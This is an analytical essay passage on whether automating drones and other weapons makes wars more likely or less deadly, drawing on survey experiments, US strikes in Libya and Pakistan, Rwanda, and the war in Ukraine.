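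Even a small increase in the number of wars might cancel out the lives saved by automation. Suppose a powerful state fights a war that kills 100 of its own soldiers, 600 enemy soldiers and 300 civilians. If automation halves deaths among the state's own soldiers, 950 people die instead of 1,000, and just over 5 percent more wars like this one would cancel the gain. If automation also halves civilian deaths, it would take 25 percent more wars.

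Some American campaigns fit the argument. In 2011 President Obama announced the intervention in Libya without asking Congress to authorise it, and van der Linden thinks this was partly because the intervention needed no ground troops. He also points to Afghanistan in 2015, after NATO had officially ended its combat mission. The United States carried out 177 drone and air strikes there in about 11 months, with little public attention. But many of the aircraft in both countries had crews, so these cases are better evidence about air power in general than about drones.

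The record in Pakistan is also mixed. American drone strikes there rose from four in 2007 to about 122 in 2010. The CIA had been using armed drones in Pakistan since 2004, so having drones cannot alone explain the increase. In 2008 the United States loosened its rules to allow strikes on groups of armed men who behaved like militants, even if nobody knew who they were. Strikes then fell to 73 in 2011 and 48 in 2012, when the government tightened its rules again. Drones made the campaign much easier, but the number of strikes also depended on what the rules allowed.

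### What survey experiments have found

Walsh and Schulzke tested whether drones make Americans more willing to support an attack. Respondents read a mock news story about a plan to attack al-Qaeda camps in Yemen and rated the plan on a seven-point scale. The researchers randomly varied whether drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers would carry out the attack.

In a representative sample of 1,000 people, the odds of a more favourable answer were 28 percent lower for an attack by paratroopers than for one by drones, after adjusting for differences such as age and party. At those odds, if 50 percent of people fully supported a drone attack, about 42 percent would fully support the same attack by paratroopers. The gap was somewhat larger in a second sample of 1,202 people recruited online. Neither sample showed a significant difference between drones and crewed aircraft. Voters probably see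 automating the terminal phase as a smaller change than removing the pilot, so it may affect their support even less.

McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, suspected that even this modest effect was overestimated. Respondents might assume that leaders choose drones for particular kinds of conflict, and so react to the conflict they imagine instead of the weapon. In three experiments, the researchers led respondents to believe that the weather had determined the choice between drones and ground troops. Support for the attack then no longer differed between the two.

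The effect is also small in Europe. *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes* (Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein, 2025) surveyed 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany in 2022, using the Yemen story with each respondent's own country as the attacker. Average support on the seven-point scale was 4.00 for drones and 3.77 for paratroopers, a difference of about a ninth of a standard deviation. Telling people that the drones would put none of their country's soldiers at risk raised support only to 4.06. Telling them that drone strikes had often killed civilians lowered support by more than a point.

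Another of Walsh and Schulzke's experiments tested whether drones make people more willing to support unnecessary fighting. About 1,150 people read about an American plan to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge. Half were told that the alternatives to American intervention would probably work, and the other half that they probably wouldn't. Good alternatives made people between 10 and 20 percent less likely to support the attack, whichever weapon they read about. If safety made people careless about using force, good alternatives should have mattered little to those who read about drones.

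Walsh and Schulzke take this as evidence that drones don't weaken the public's preference for using force only as a last resort. But the alternatives in the story were giving the Iraqi troops weapons or flying in more Iraqi troops. Respondents therefore had no peaceful option, and some may have wanted Iraqis to do the fighting.

Fewer studies have covered autonomous weapons. In 2016 Michael Horowitz found that Americans were more willing to use them if doing so would protect American troops. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, whose 2013 survey found that most Americans opposed such weapons, criticised his method in Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016). Some of his respondents were told to assume that the weapons would protect troops and work better than the alternatives. Horowitz defended his study in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes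 and autonomous weapons* (2016), but called her critique important. His result suggests that the argument from force protection persuades people who accept its premises, but it doesn't show whether they would accept those premises without being told to.

In a survey described by Good Authority, Americans who favour autonomous weapons usually mention "our troops" or national security, and few mention foreign civilians. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* points out that most experiments have also used American respondents, and often "terrorist" targets, which may inflate approval.

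The most recent large survey suggests that automation could make a war less popular. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country, including China and the United States. But the questions were about uses of AI in general, not about whether people would support a particular war.

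### Why surveys say little about governments

A survey can show how people react to a story about a planned attack, but governments don't have to follow public opinion, and the public can't object to a strike it never hears about. These experiments also mostly measure support for starting to use force. Support for a long war may depend more on casualties that have already happened, and automation could matter more in that case.

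Walsh and Schulzke cite research suggesting that American officials overestimate how much the public minds losing soldiers. If so, drones could make a president readier to fight even if they had no effect on public opinion. Luban's claim that President Clinton would not have intervened in Kosovo if he had needed ground troops is also about how a leader expects the public to react to casualties.

The RAND dissertation *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, which models a confrontation between major powers over a third country, identifies three ways besides lower casualties that autonomous weapons could make war more likely. They may improve the chance of success, make war cheaper, or increase the political benefits of fighting. A drone with a higher hit rate could therefore tempt an aggressor even if the aggressor's crews were in as much danger as before. None of these effects is certain, and better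 weapons can also help a defender deter an attack.

Even if states used force more often after acquiring armed drones, that would not prove the drones caused the increase, since states often buy weapons because they expect to fight.

### Body armour and bomb disposal

Erich Riesen replies in his Blog of the APA essay that the same objection applies to any technology that makes fighting safer. Body armour and field hospitals also reduce an army's losses, yet nobody thinks it should give them up to discourage its government from fighting. He adds that how far safety encourages war is an empirical question, and that critics need evidence that autonomous weapons are different.

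Some critics accept that protective equipment can raise the same problem. Simpson and Sparrow (2014), in *Nanotechnologically Enhanced Combat Systems*, worry about "battle-suits" that would make a powerful state's soldiers almost invulnerable. Yet Sparrow says in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems* (2010) that he has no objection to robots that clear mines or disarm roadside bombs. These robots also save soldiers' lives, so they too could make war a little easier to start.

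Riesen's reply shows that the lowered threshold is not a sufficient reason to reject a weapon, but it doesn't show that the effect is negligible. A technology that saves nearly every soldier could affect a government's decisions much more than a better helmet does. The effect depends on how much danger the new technology removes, however, and automating a Reaper removes almost none. The objection is more serious for an army of machines that replaced infantry.

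Simmons-Edler and colleagues would prevent this by banning the use of autonomous weapons without a significant human presence on the battlefield. Their proposal would keep a government's own soldiers in danger partly to restrain the government. A soldier defending his country could reasonably object to being put at risk for this purpose, especially if he is a conscript and his government did not start the war.

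Governments could be restrained in other ways, such as by requiring a parliamentary vote before they use force and making them publish civilian casualties. The European experiment supports publishing casualties, since a single sentence about civilian deaths lowered support at least four times as much as using drones raised it. In a 2026 experiment described in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, civilian harm was the strongest reason for opposing a strike. Both findings suggest that voters can restrain a government even when none of their own soldiers die, provided they learn about civilian deaths.

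### Rescues that never happen

Fear of losing soldiers can also prevent a justified war. According to Walsh and Schulzke, Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu argue that drones could make humanitarian interventions possible when a government will help only if the risk to its soldiers is low. If an intervention kills 200 people but saves 10,000, it would be a mistake to judge it only by the deaths it causes.

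During the Rwandan genocide in 1994, extremists killed ten Belgian peacekeepers, and Belgium withdrew the rest. One group of Belgian soldiers had been protecting about 2,000 people at a school in Kigali. After the soldiers left, militias killed most of those people. If safer technology had led Belgium to stay, it could have saved many lives.

But it would have needed the right technology. The people at the school needed someone to guard the gate, feed them and get them out. Strike drones might have destroyed some roadblocks, but the killers moved among their victims and often used machetes, so a drone that selected its own targets would have had to tell killers from victims.

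It is also unclear whether governments would use safer weapons mainly for humanitarian intervention. Of the four purposes Walsh and Schulzke compared, Americans were most supportive of using force against terrorists and least supportive of using it for humanitarian intervention. Beauchamp and Savulescu are right that a lower threshold for using force can be good, but whether it is good on balance depends on which wars it makes possible.

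### A country that has already been invaded

Ukraine was invaded and had to choose between surrendering and fighting, so making its soldiers safer can hardly be blamed for starting the war. The concern that safer strikes lower the threshold for war therefore gives Ukraine very little reason to refuse automation, although safer strikes could still affect how long it fights and what peace terms it would accept.

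Automation could also help Russia keep fighting. Russia has continued its invasion despite enormous losses, so casualties have not restrained its government much. The RAND dissertation found that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian public support for a hypothetical intervention.

Losses may restrain Russia more by leaving it short of soldiers than by turning the public against the war. When it called up reservists in September 2022, hundreds of thousands of Russians left the country. A government that wants to avoid another call-up may eventually have to slow its attacks, unless machines can do some of the soldiers' work. Automation could then prolong the invasion even if it didn't change Russians' opinion of the war.

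### How an enemy might respond

An enemy who can't reach the people attacking him may attack someone else. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect weaker states and armed groups to respond to armies of machines with terrorism, assassinations and attacks on civilians. Such attacks would be wrong, and the attackers would bear most of the blame. But a government that can foresee them should count them among the likely harms of its policy.

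The war in Ukraine provides little direct evidence for this prediction, because Russia attacked civilians even when it could also attack soldiers. It was attacking Ukrainian cities and power stations long before automation became common, and its drone pilots hunted civilians around Kherson while Ukrainian crews were well within range.

Danger could also shift to civilians in a more ordinary way. A drone pilot who moves from a dugout to an office in Kyiv is still a lawful target, but is now surrounded by civilians. If software replaces the pilot, the enemy gains more by attacking drone factories, which are also lawful targets but have civilian workers. Moving pilots and production away from homes would help, and the defender has a duty to do this where feasible.

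The enemy can automate in response. After Ukraine's "Terminator" trial and Russia's reported tests over Zaporizhzhia, each army can cite the other's trials as a reason to continue its own. The public may react similarly. *AI on the Battlefield?* reports a survey of 2,500 Americans in which people who saw other countries as competitors were more likely to support lethal autonomous weapons.

President Zelensky dismissed Mykhailo Fedorov as Ukraine's defence minister in July 2026. In September, Fedorov launched "Army of Robots", which is his own initiative rather than a government programme. *War's next tech leap* (Mukhina, 2026) reported that he wants machines to take over the deadliest jobs on the battlefield. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Former Ukrainian defense minister unveils 'Army of Robots'*, humanoid robots would begin with simple tasks such as reloading a machine gun or changing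 a battery. Fedorov reportedly also wants one to kill a Russian soldier within six months.

According to the project's website, Russia copies technology quickly, so the answer is "full autonomy" instead of more people at the front. But if Russia copies quickly, it will presumably copy autonomous robots too. Ukraine might still benefit, since it has fewer soldiers to lose and could stay a few months ahead. Still, the argument supports only a temporary advantage, because both armies may end up with the same machines.

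### Machines on both sides

Whether automation on both sides would save lives depends on which people the machines replace. Suppose enemy drones kill 20 drone crew members and 480 other soldiers in each of two armies every month, or 1,000 people in all. Both armies automate their drones. Crew deaths fall by half, but the drones hit more often and kill 50 percent more other soldiers. The monthly total rises to 1,460.

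If ground robots also let both armies withdraw two thirds of those other soldiers, and deaths among them fell in proportion, the total would drop to 500. On these invented numbers, automating only the drones makes the war deadlier, while also replacing infantry halves the deaths. Fedorov's plan to use robots for the most dangerous jobs could therefore save many more lives than software that steers a drone for its last few hundred metres.

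Civilians might not share this gain. If soldiers leave an area and some residents stay, civilians make up a larger share of the people a searching drone might find. As in Burgoon's example, software with the same error rate would then be wrong about more of its human targets. Governments might also find it easier to continue a war in which few of their soldiers died, and people near the front would then live with the threat of drone strikes for longer.

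If machines did most of the fighting, however, armies could program their drones to attack only machines. This would spare soldiers and most civilians, though a drone might still mistake a tractor for a military vehicle. Neither army seems to be moving in that direction. Fedorov's reported six-month goal is to kill a person, and Brovdi's monthly target for drone crews counts only hits on soldiers.

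Ukraine could change some of these incentives fairly easily. Its units already earn points for confirmed strikes, reconnaissance, and robotic supply or evacuation missions, and they exchange the points for new equipment. The government could award more points for missions that keep soldiers off the road or bring the wounded back.

Ukrainian units now order interceptors more often than any other type of drone through the government's online market. Interceptors hunt reconnaissance drones and the long-range drones that Russia launches at cities. Automating the last seconds of an interception carries much less moral risk than automating an attack on a trench, because the target has nobody on board. Destroying it may also save the people below, although falling debris can still kill someone.
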